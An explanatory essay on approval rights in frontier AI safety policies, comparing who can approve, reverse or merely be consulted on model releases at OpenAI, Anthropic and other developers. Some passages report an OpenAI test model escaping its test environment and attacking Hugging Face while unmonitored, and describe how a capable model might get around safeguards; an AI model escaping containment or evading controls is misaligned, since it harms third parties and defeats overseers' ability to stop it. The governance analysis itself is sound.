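# Who holds approval rights in frontier AI safety policies

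## What an approval right is and where one is written down

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before such a company trains a new model further, lets its own staff use it or releases it to the public, somebody has to decide that the danger is acceptable. Many of the large developers have published a policy on how they make that decision, and governments have begun to write rules about it. Such a policy is generally called a safety framework, and it describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

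The frameworks differ on who decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires approval from the chief executive and one designated officer, and the board of directors normally learns of the decision afterwards. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but neither company normally needs its board's agreement before a release.

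A person or body holds an approval right when an act may not go ahead without their agreement. Many people can have a say in a release, even a strong one, without holding an approval right.

### Safety frameworks and the documents around them

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI (2025) dates its own to December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve as of December 2025, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All twelve include a passage on accountability, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

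A policy can state when a company must halt without saying who can order the halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Somebody still had to judge whether a model had reached that level, but the rule determined what happened next. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now states that it cannot commit on its own to the protections it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes periodic Risk Reports in which it argues whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Because the new policy fixes less in advance, more depends on whoever accepts that argument.

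The offices and powers in OpenAI's April 2025 framework may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had found the document, most of it from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI was still applying it two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documents that should exist before a frontier training run continues, and added that the company was working on a framework to codify them.

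Documents other than the safety framework can also assign authority over a model. A company's charter sets out who elects the directors and what the directors must prioritize. At Anthropic, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the board. In company law, "consent" can mean a formal written resolution by directors or shareholders, while in ordinary use it means agreement by a party whose own rights or interests are at stake. When OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, it made commitments about safety decisions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so some of its internal arrangements are now promises to public authorities. Contracts with investors, cloud suppliers, testers and customers can also carry conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts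 for consistency with it, which implies that a contract could conflict with the policy.

California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. According to GovAI, company frameworks had themselves served as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company can have more than one framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California law and for Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When that framework appeared in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses legal requirements that exceed it in separate documents. It matters which document contains an approval right,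 because California's duty to comply applies to the framework the company adopted under the statute.

### What each verb gives its holder

These documents hand out power through a small number of verbs. In rough order of strength, with "oversee" at the bottom because it guarantees the least on its own:

| Verb | What the holder can do | What happens if the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Withhold agreement, and so stop the act beforehand | The act waits |
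| Reverse | Undo a decision that someone else has made | The decision stands |
| Recommend | Give advice that the decision-maker may reject | The act goes ahead, unless the advice is a required step |
| Consult | Give a view that the decision-maker had a duty to ask for | The act goes ahead once the decision-maker has asked |
| Notify | Learn of a decision, often after the fact | Nothing changes |
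| Oversee | See and question decisions, and reverse them only where the text adds that power | The decision stands |

The right-hand column shows what happens if the approver doesn't respond, which is often more informative than the verb. A sign-off is a named person's recorded agreement. It is an approval right only if the act must wait for the signature, and if a release can go out without it, the signature is just a record.

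Suppose an invented company, Halden, has a chief executive and a board safety committee of four. Its policy has one sentence on releases, which allows the chief executive to release a model once the safety committee has approved it. When a model is ready, two committee members have doubts about a test of its hacking skills, and the vote splits two to two. The committee has not approved the model, so the chief executive may not release it.

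With the same people and the same evidence, the committee's power depends on the verb that defines its role. If a release needs the committee's approval, two worried members out of four can stop it. If the committee "may reverse" a release, reversal takes a majority of three, so the two doubters cannot take the model off the market. If the chief executive must "consult" the committee, she has to hear the members' doubts but can release the model even if all four object. If she must only "notify" the committee, its members may learn of the release after it happens, and they cannot stop it either.

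Some acts are also easier to reverse than others. Halden can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people already have copies, and the Monday vote comes too late to undo the release.

A right to recommend can become an unintended veto. If Halden's chief executive could act only after receiving the committee's recommendation, the committee could block a release by never finishing its report. OpenAI prevents this by letting its leadership decide without the participation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and it states that the SAG has no ability to "filibuster".

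Real documents are less clear than Halden's about who approves what. In a summary of its framework, OpenAI describes the SAG's recommendations as "ranging from approving deployment" to asking for more tests, but says leadership makes the final decision, so the group's "approval" is advice. OpenAI's later governance framework says a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but the sentence doesn't name an approver. Passive verbs are worth checking in any such text because they can leave out who decides.

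OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, is a harder case. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign page about OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's task as "overseeing and reviewing" safety processes. It reports, with evident doubt, that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right, including a power to halt releases. Judging by the quoted words alone, the doubt is reasonable, because overseeing and reviewing do not make anything wait for the committee's approval. If the committee has a power to halt releases from another source, that power is strong, but it is closer to reversal than to approval because the committee has to notice the problem and act.

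Anthropic's policy distinguishes more clearly between approval, consultation and notification. When the company selects outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, it must consult the board and get the LTBT's approval. Changes to the policy itself require the board's approval and consultation with the LTBT. Anthropic normally only notifies the board and the LTBT of an approved Risk Report. However, it needs explicit approval from both when a major part of the decision to go ahead is a marginal risk analysis, an argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks.

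### Three meanings of oversight

"Oversight" is the slipperiest of these words because it has three unrelated uses in the same field.

In company law and management, a board oversees managers by asking for reports and by questioning and sometimes overruling the chief executive. Under OpenAI's framework, the SSC gets "visibility" into processes and can demand information, while a separate sentence gives the board the power to reverse a decision. Without that sentence, the oversight would remain, but nothing in the framework could stop a release.

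A regulator's power over a firm comes from public law and varies by statute. Some regulators can only collect reports, while others can fine firms or order products off the market. The European Commission has enforcement powers of this kind over providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. If a release had to wait for that decision, the third party would hold an approval right.

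The remaining use concerns human oversight of machines. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the user may not act on a match unless at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is a true approval right, but it covers only an act based on one output of the system, and the people who confirm a match have no say in whether the developer releases the system.

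AI companies also write about human oversight in documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution, which sets out the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, though it may disagree openly. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ruled out evading shutdown as a goal for the model to pursue. Neither passage gives any employee, director or official a vote on a release. Under the constitution, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say by default when the people Claude answers to disagree about safety. Even if Claude behaved exactly as Anthropic hopes, that would not settle who controls those processes.

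OpenAI's framework uses "oversight" in three senses. The SAG "oversees" the policy but has no veto. The board has an "oversight role" and can reverse decisions. "Human oversight" of a model's actions is a technical safeguard, which may include requiring a human to approve an agent's actions. A company could therefore truthfully report strong oversight of its models even if nobody outside management could hold up a release.

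### Why a right to decide can be empty

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided a decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the results. They grouped initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They claimed that when decision-makers don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations survive better if different people handle management and control.

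In these terms, Anthropic's experts initiate when they draft a Risk Report, its chief executive and RSO ratify, and its board and trust normally monitor. At OpenAI, the chief executive ratifies and the board monitors, with a power to step in. Fama and Jensen saw the board as the top of a firm's control system, ratifying important decisions as well as monitoring them. Both companies instead let the person who runs the business ratify. One argument for this is that releases are frequent, the evidence is technical, and directors who meet a few times a year may add little but delay. But Fama and Jensen were worried about managers who gamble with shareholders' money, and most of the people a catastrophic model would hurt hold no shares and elect no directors. The reason for separating ratification from management is therefore, if anything, stronger here, and a board that answers to investors only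 partly addresses it.

Moving the right to the board would not settle the matter either. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal, who holds the right, and an agent, who proposes projects. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. Each can raise that probability through effort. If the principal is informed, she picks a project. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough for his choice to be better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project is chosen.

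The principal therefore has real authority with probability *E*, and the agent with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.2 for a busy board and *e* is 0.8 for a full-time technical staff, the board holds the formal right in every case but makes the choice in only 20% of them. The staff makes the choice in 64%, and nothing goes ahead in the other 16%. Raising *E* reduces what the agent gains by finding things out, because his knowledge counts only when the principal is uninformed.

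A principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposals only if she trusts the agent. If she suspected that the agent's favourite project would hurt her, she would refuse it, and what happens by default when she says nothing would matter again. A badly informed board with an approval right can say "not yet" and wait for better evidence, but one with only a reversal power has to find a reason to act, and its lack of information stops it from finding one.

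This helps explain some of the companies' rules. When Anthropic (2026) gave the LTBT approval over outside reviewers in April, it also let the trust request an external review and formally required regular briefings. Both changes add to *E*. The timing of outside reviews helps less. Outside reviewers may receive a Risk Report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of receiving it, so the directors and trustees could finish their own review before the independent one arrives. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having the outside review come first.

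Management can be uninformed as well. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Without monitoring, the people with the formal right to stop the model lacked the information that would have shown they needed to.

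## Who signs off on a model inside the company

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive signs off on the ordinary decision to go ahead with a model, and at Anthropic a second officer must also sign. The companies differ more in who writes up the evidence beforehand, who gets to criticise it, and whether the critics owe their positions to the person they are advising.

### OpenAI's chief executive decides on advice

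Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI first tests models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research itself). In each area, it defines a "High" model as one that significantly increases an existing danger and a "Critical" model as one that introduces a new kind of danger. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

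Every covered model first goes through automated tests meant to approximate the most that a determined attacker could get out of it. The testers therefore use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best supporting software available. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report.

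The SAG considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than relying on the score alone. It can ask for a "deep dive", which might mean human experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. If it concludes that the model has not reached High or Critical, it can recommend no further action.

If the model has reached one of those levels, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the proposed release, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimates the residual risk (the risk that remains with them in place). For a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch a persistent user in time, or that only vetted biologists will get access. It needs test results from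 people trying to break the refusals to support the first argument, and evidence of how much misuse the monitoring catches, and how quickly, to support the second. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework which team writes either report.

The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. They all go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk.

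This evidence leaves more to judgement than OpenAI's earlier method did. In February 2025 OpenAI described a scorecard that measured each risk before and after safety measures. Two months later it stopped re-running the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed. Dropping those tests was probably right, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer a cleverer version of it. But it is much harder to show that somebody was wrong to find a risk "sufficiently" minimised than to compare a score with a limit.

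The framework forbids releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards, but unless the board steps in, the chief executive decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the SAG finds that a model's biology safeguards fall short and the chief executive thinks they are good enough, the chief executive may reject the finding and release the model without admitting to any breach.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning and, for major releases, to publish its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The list of what it will publish doesn't include whether leadership followed the SAG's advice, so outsiders might never find out if it didn't. Employees might notice, because they can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information.

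The framework sets no conditions on the chief executive's power to delegate, so the chief executive could give the decision to the executive in charge of the product that depends on the model. OpenAI also does not commit to publishing who made a given decision.

### What the Safety Advisory Group controls

The people who advise on a release depend on the person they advise, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make, so the SAG's recommendation to the chief executive could be one person's view. The framework sets no minimum size for the group, no voting rule and no protection against removal mid-term.

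OpenAI says the short terms are meant to balance fresh perspectives with continuity, and a company might well want that. Whatever the motive, short terms make the advisers less independent. A chief executive who dislikes their advice doesn't have to overrule it very often, because the advisers can be replaced within a year.

The SAG makes some decisions itself, early in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It makes the final determination when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. It can also seek independent expert opinion on the evidence. These powers may matter more than the recommendation at the end. If the threat models leave out a danger, nobody designs a test for it, and the Capabilities Report that reaches leadership will show no sign of it.

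However, leadership can decide without the SAG, under the clause that denies the SAG a "filibuster". The clause is broader than it needs to be. OpenAI could have given the SAG ten days to report and let leadership go ahead after that, which would prevent a filibuster and still guarantee that someone had reviewed the model. As written, leadership doesn't have to wait at all. The clause also isn't limited to emergencies, for which OpenAI has a separate fast track. When a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently while the chair coordinates an immediate reaction with leadership.

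### OpenAI's reviews between stages

The 2025 framework is mostly about release. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a procedure that covers a model's whole life. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the procedure has three stages. During research, staff train, test and use the model in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work outside that environment. External deployment is release to customers and the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that evaluates both the model and its safeguards.

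Internal deployment is a big step because the model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether staff can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past programming work to see how the model would have acted. Before a public release, it runs more evaluations, adds outside testing for the most capable models, and reviews the monitoring alerts raised while employees were using the model. Whoever decides on release should therefore have better evidence than under a procedure that relied on tests alone.

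It is less clear who decides at each stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that the SAG "may" check decisions at each stage and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, but it names nobody who conducts or signs the review. A required review can stop a model only if somebody can fail the model. The review is a weak safeguard if the research team that wants to move ahead also conducts it, and a SAG that checks only some of the decisions may not notice.

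OpenAI now has a central system, the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output from frontier research jobs also stops by default if the Control Room fails. The 2025 framework takes the opposite approach to human review, because leadership can decide on a release without input from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

### Anthropic requires two approvals

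In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the procedure centres on the Risk Report, which covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Staff experts assess the risks and write the report. Anthropic then collects internal comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually also asks trusted outsiders for their views. It may revise the draft in response.

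The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) for approval, along with the internal comments and any available outside ones. The two officers make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose approval they need only when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role.

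Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If it publishes one in March and has a new model ready in May, there may be no new report for anyone to approve. The two officers might already have approved the release as one of the plans that followed from the March report. If they didn't, the release depends on another provision, which lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the RSO's duties. That provision doesn't mention the chief executive, and Anthropic doesn't define "relevant".

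When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it also has to publish an analysis of that model. The policy has no approval step for this analysis. When Anthropic deploys a model internally between reports, it has to discuss in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is useful for learning from mistakes, but employees may have been using the model for months by then.

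Besides approving decisions, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts, oversees the policy's implementation (including whether it has enough resources), handles reports of breaches, and makes judgement calls on what the policy means. The role therefore combines what Fama and Jensen called management and control. For example, an RSO who had failed to get enough people for a safeguard would later have to judge whether that safeguard was good enough.

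Anthropic's policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". It doesn't name the RSO or specify who appoints them or who can remove them. It also has no rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. The most natural reading is that each would have a veto, because both receive the report and both make the determination.

On that reading, the RSO has a veto, which is a stronger position than the SAG has at OpenAI, where the chief executive can decline the group's advice. But if the chief executive can replace the RSO, they might get around a veto by appointing a more agreeable officer. The RSO also has some leverage, since the power to interpret the policy presumably covers the sentence about who has to approve. Oddly, the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, though it has rules about who must approve the choice of outside reviewers and how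 soon to ask for their comments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named decider | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO for a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it; the RSO for other "relevant" decisions |
| Delegation | Allowed, with no limit on who the delegate is | No provision for it |
| Reviewer's power | The SAG recommends, and leadership can reject the advice or decide without it | Staff comment on the draft, and the comments go to the deciders, the board and the LTBT |
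| Who appoints the reviewer | OpenAI's leadership | Not stated for staff who comment, or for the RSO |

Other developers often don't identify who decides in their rules on dangerous capabilities. In the passages METR collected in December 2025, Meta says "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk level and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Microsoft uses deeper testing to inform decisions about safeguards and deployment. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, lists capabilities that would call for "strict, proactive measures", and xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize". Google DeepMind defines levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards.

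Amazon is more specific about who acts. Once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team" will apply appropriate safeguards. But that team built the model, so somebody else would need to judge whether it had done enough. Meta's promise to stop has a similar gap. It becomes binding when somebody concludes that Meta can't reduce the risk, and a team that believes it needs just one more month to work on safeguards can put off that conclusion for a long time. To find out who decides in these companies, a reader has to look beyond the threshold rules to the separate provisions on accountability.

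### Staff can report a breach but not hold up a release

Employees often notice a problem before the people who approve a model do. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how the company is applying it. OpenAI has committed to track and investigate these reports, and to take proportionate corrective action if they are correct.

Under the disclosure policy that 日本時事新聞 describes, any employee can propose publishing an incident. If people disagree about whether to publish it, the SAG decides. This gives the SAG a decision of its own after something has gone wrong.

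Anthropic staff can report a possible breach of the company's safety policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients that include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

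Employees can report a problem only if they can see it. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That is a real trade-off, and 200 is still a lot of readers, but some employees who could once have compared the full evidence with the decision may no longer be able to.

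Neither policy makes a release wait for an investigation. Say an engineer reports on Tuesday that the team skipped a required test, and the release is on Thursday. Both companies would have to look into it, but either could still release the model on schedule. At Anthropic, the RSO might see the report in time to withhold approval, but the engineer would have no power to do so. If the RSO had already approved and saw no reason to reconsider, the board might first hear of the complaint in the next quarterly update. At OpenAI, the engineer would have to persuade someone in leadership or get the board's attention.

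A company could easily change this by requiring a short delay before release whenever a report alleges that a specific required step did not happen, which is usually easy to check. Someone could misuse the rule to hold up a release they disliked for other reasons, but a two-day limit and a narrow list of qualifying complaints would remove most of that risk.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

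Anyone who approves a model based on a report relies on the people who wrote it. When OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023, it set up a dedicated Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI governance documents. The Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

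In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

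The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin attached the denial to the article and acknowledged that the outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

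Both accounts describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, and Constantin noted that this arrangement was not in dispute. The accounts differ on whether a team still exists in any useful sense. The denial shows that one executive is responsible for all the subjects, which the original report left out, but it doesn't show that any group of people still works across them.

That could matter because some dangers cross the boundaries. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model with strong hacking skills that could also carry out long plans on its own. Such a model might get around the company's technical safeguards, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks. A cybersecurity team could rate the hacking skills correctly and still miss this danger if another team judged the model's independence. The SAG, whose members come from different parts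 of the company, is supposed to bring such evidence together, but it can only use what the reports contain or what it thinks to ask for.

None of this changed anyone's formal rights. The 2025 framework doesn't give the Preparedness team any task by name, so OpenAI could have disbanded the team without changing the written approval procedure. The chief executive would still decide and the SAG would still advise, even if its advice had become much worse.

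### The case for leaving it to the chief executive

Executives can decide faster and know more about the technology than a board that meets a few times a year. There is also a case for making one person accountable, because each member of a committee can assume that the others examined the difficult part.

A less obvious advantage of having the chief executive sign off is that they can also fix the problems a review finds. At OpenAI, leadership is also responsible for resourcing the framework. If the SAG finds a safeguard too weak, the chief executive can assign engineers to it the same day, while a committee with only veto power can only withhold approval until someone else fixes it.

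The objection to having the chief executive sign off is that the same person answers for revenue. A delay can immediately lead to lost sales, impatient investors and a competitor's announcement, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. Even a chief executive who isn't reckless therefore faces pressure toward release on every close call. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its published safety goals, which it says can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

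Anthropic also treats chief executives as a possible risk. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that companies have controls strong enough to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. This recommendation covers using a model, not releasing one. But if a company shouldn't have to trust its chief executive to use such a model properly, it is hard to see why that person's judgement alone should be enough to release it. Anthropic's requirement of a second approval at least partly addresses this problem.

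The arguments for letting executives decide are also weaker than they seem. Quick decisions require someone who is available every day, but the RSO or the head of safety could fill that role as well as the chief executive. Executives know more than directors, but the SAG should know more than the chief executive about the details of a particular model, so the same argument would favour giving the SAG a veto. Accountability depends on people being able to see who decided and on what advice, and OpenAI does not promise to publish either.

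The arguments for letting the chief executive make the final decision don't justify letting the chief executive also choose the advisers. OpenAI could leave the final decision where it is, have the board appoint the Safety Advisory Group for fixed terms, and publicly report each time leadership rejects the group's advice. These changes would not delay releases. Anthropic could similarly protect the independence of its Responsible Scaling Officer by writing down who appoints the officer and requiring the board to approve any dismissal.

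## What boards, safety committees and trusts can stop

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive approves a model, and part-time directors and trustees might overrule that decision. OpenAI has a safety committee on its nonprofit's board. Anthropic has a board of directors and a separate trust. To stop a model, members of these bodies need the legal power to do so. They also need to hear about the model in time, get help with the evidence, and be willing to cost the company money.

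### Five descriptions of one committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Each organisation has its own board, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the nonprofit's board.

When the board formed the committee in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members, though he later left. In February 2025 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Two months later the *Preparedness Framework* gave the committee "visibility" into processes and let it demand reports, but gave "the Board" the power to reverse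 decisions. The October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the committee halt releases. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI promised to present material changes to that document to the committee "for oversight".

| Description | What the committee can do | If the committee does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 announcement | Make recommendations to the board | The board can decide anyway |
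| February 2025 statement | Delay a release | The release goes ahead |
| April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* | See processes, review decisions and demand reports; the board can reverse a decision | The decision stands |
| October 2025 agreements | Require safeguards, up to halting a release; California's also promises an "effective approval right" | The release goes ahead, unless the approval right makes it wait |
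| May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* | Look at material changes to the framework | The changes stand |

The committee may not have kept gaining and losing power, since OpenAI wrote these documents for different readers and didn't need to list every power in each one. Still, someone who read only the two safety frameworks would conclude that the SSC can't stop a model. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI must follow under California law, just refers readers to the older framework for more detail on who decides about deployment.

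Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't updated the older framework since before the restructuring, so the framework doesn't distinguish between the nonprofit's board and the company's. "The Board may reverse a decision" could now refer to either. The two boards share most of their members, but members owe different duties on each.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people the charities are meant to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This authority gave Delaware and California leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure, and both states agreed not to object only if OpenAI made promises about safety.

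In the California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same power among its conditions. OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the state's consent, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes over it.

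The part about thresholds makes this power much broader because the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, if the Safety Advisory Group rates a model's biological capabilities below "High" but the committee thinks the tests were too easy, the committee can still hold the model back.

It's less clear whether a release has to wait for the committee. In the California agreement, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit and the company would sign a separate contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, consistent with existing practice. Not For Private Gain said the committee "supposedly" has this right. If the contract requires approval before a release, a committee that is too busy or evenly split to decide would block the release; otherwise, the release would go ahead. OpenAI hasn't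 published the contract, and the word "effective" suggests that this isn't an ordinary approval right.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays, and that its requests for more data "prior to final review" had caused others. If the committee conducts a final review of each major model, releases probably wait for it, at least by custom, which is easier to abandon than a contract term.

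The SSC's basic authority comes from another unpublished document, a written consent (a formal resolution) that every member of the nonprofit's board signed on 15 September 2024. The California agreement quotes one phrase from it, about "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes in the development and deployment of models. The agreement puts the word "including" before the phrase, so the consent seems to grant other powers, but outsiders don't know what they are.

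OpenAI also hasn't said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The phrase sets the scope of both the committee's approval right and a duty of the company's directors. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) rated this duty the most important improvement the two states secured.

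Suppose OpenAI's engineers find a training method that makes a model much cheaper to run but its reasoning harder to monitor. If adopting the method counts as a safety decision, the directors have to ignore the savings and the SSC gets a say. If it counts as an engineering decision, they can weigh the savings and the SSC may never hear about it. Whoever labels the decision therefore has considerable power over the outcome. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could also have been labelled either way.

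The agreements leave a similar gap around unreleased models. The most drastic measure they name is halting a release, which would not have stopped the combination of OpenAI's models that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The committee could argue that pausing a test or a training run is also a "mitigation measure", and the quoted phrase from the written consent does cover development. That seems like the better reading, but neither state said so explicitly.

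### Information, staff and time

Under the California agreement, the SSC's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. The chair also receives whatever the directors regularly receive, and any extra safety information they get. This is a strong right, but it depends on what management tells the directors. The *Preparedness Framework* helps by letting the committee demand reports, though its members have to know what to ask for. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

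The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

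The nonprofit has a right to more help than this. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the company must give it the staff, research access and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the SSC has no analysts of its own, the most likely reason is that the nonprofit's board hasn't insisted on them.

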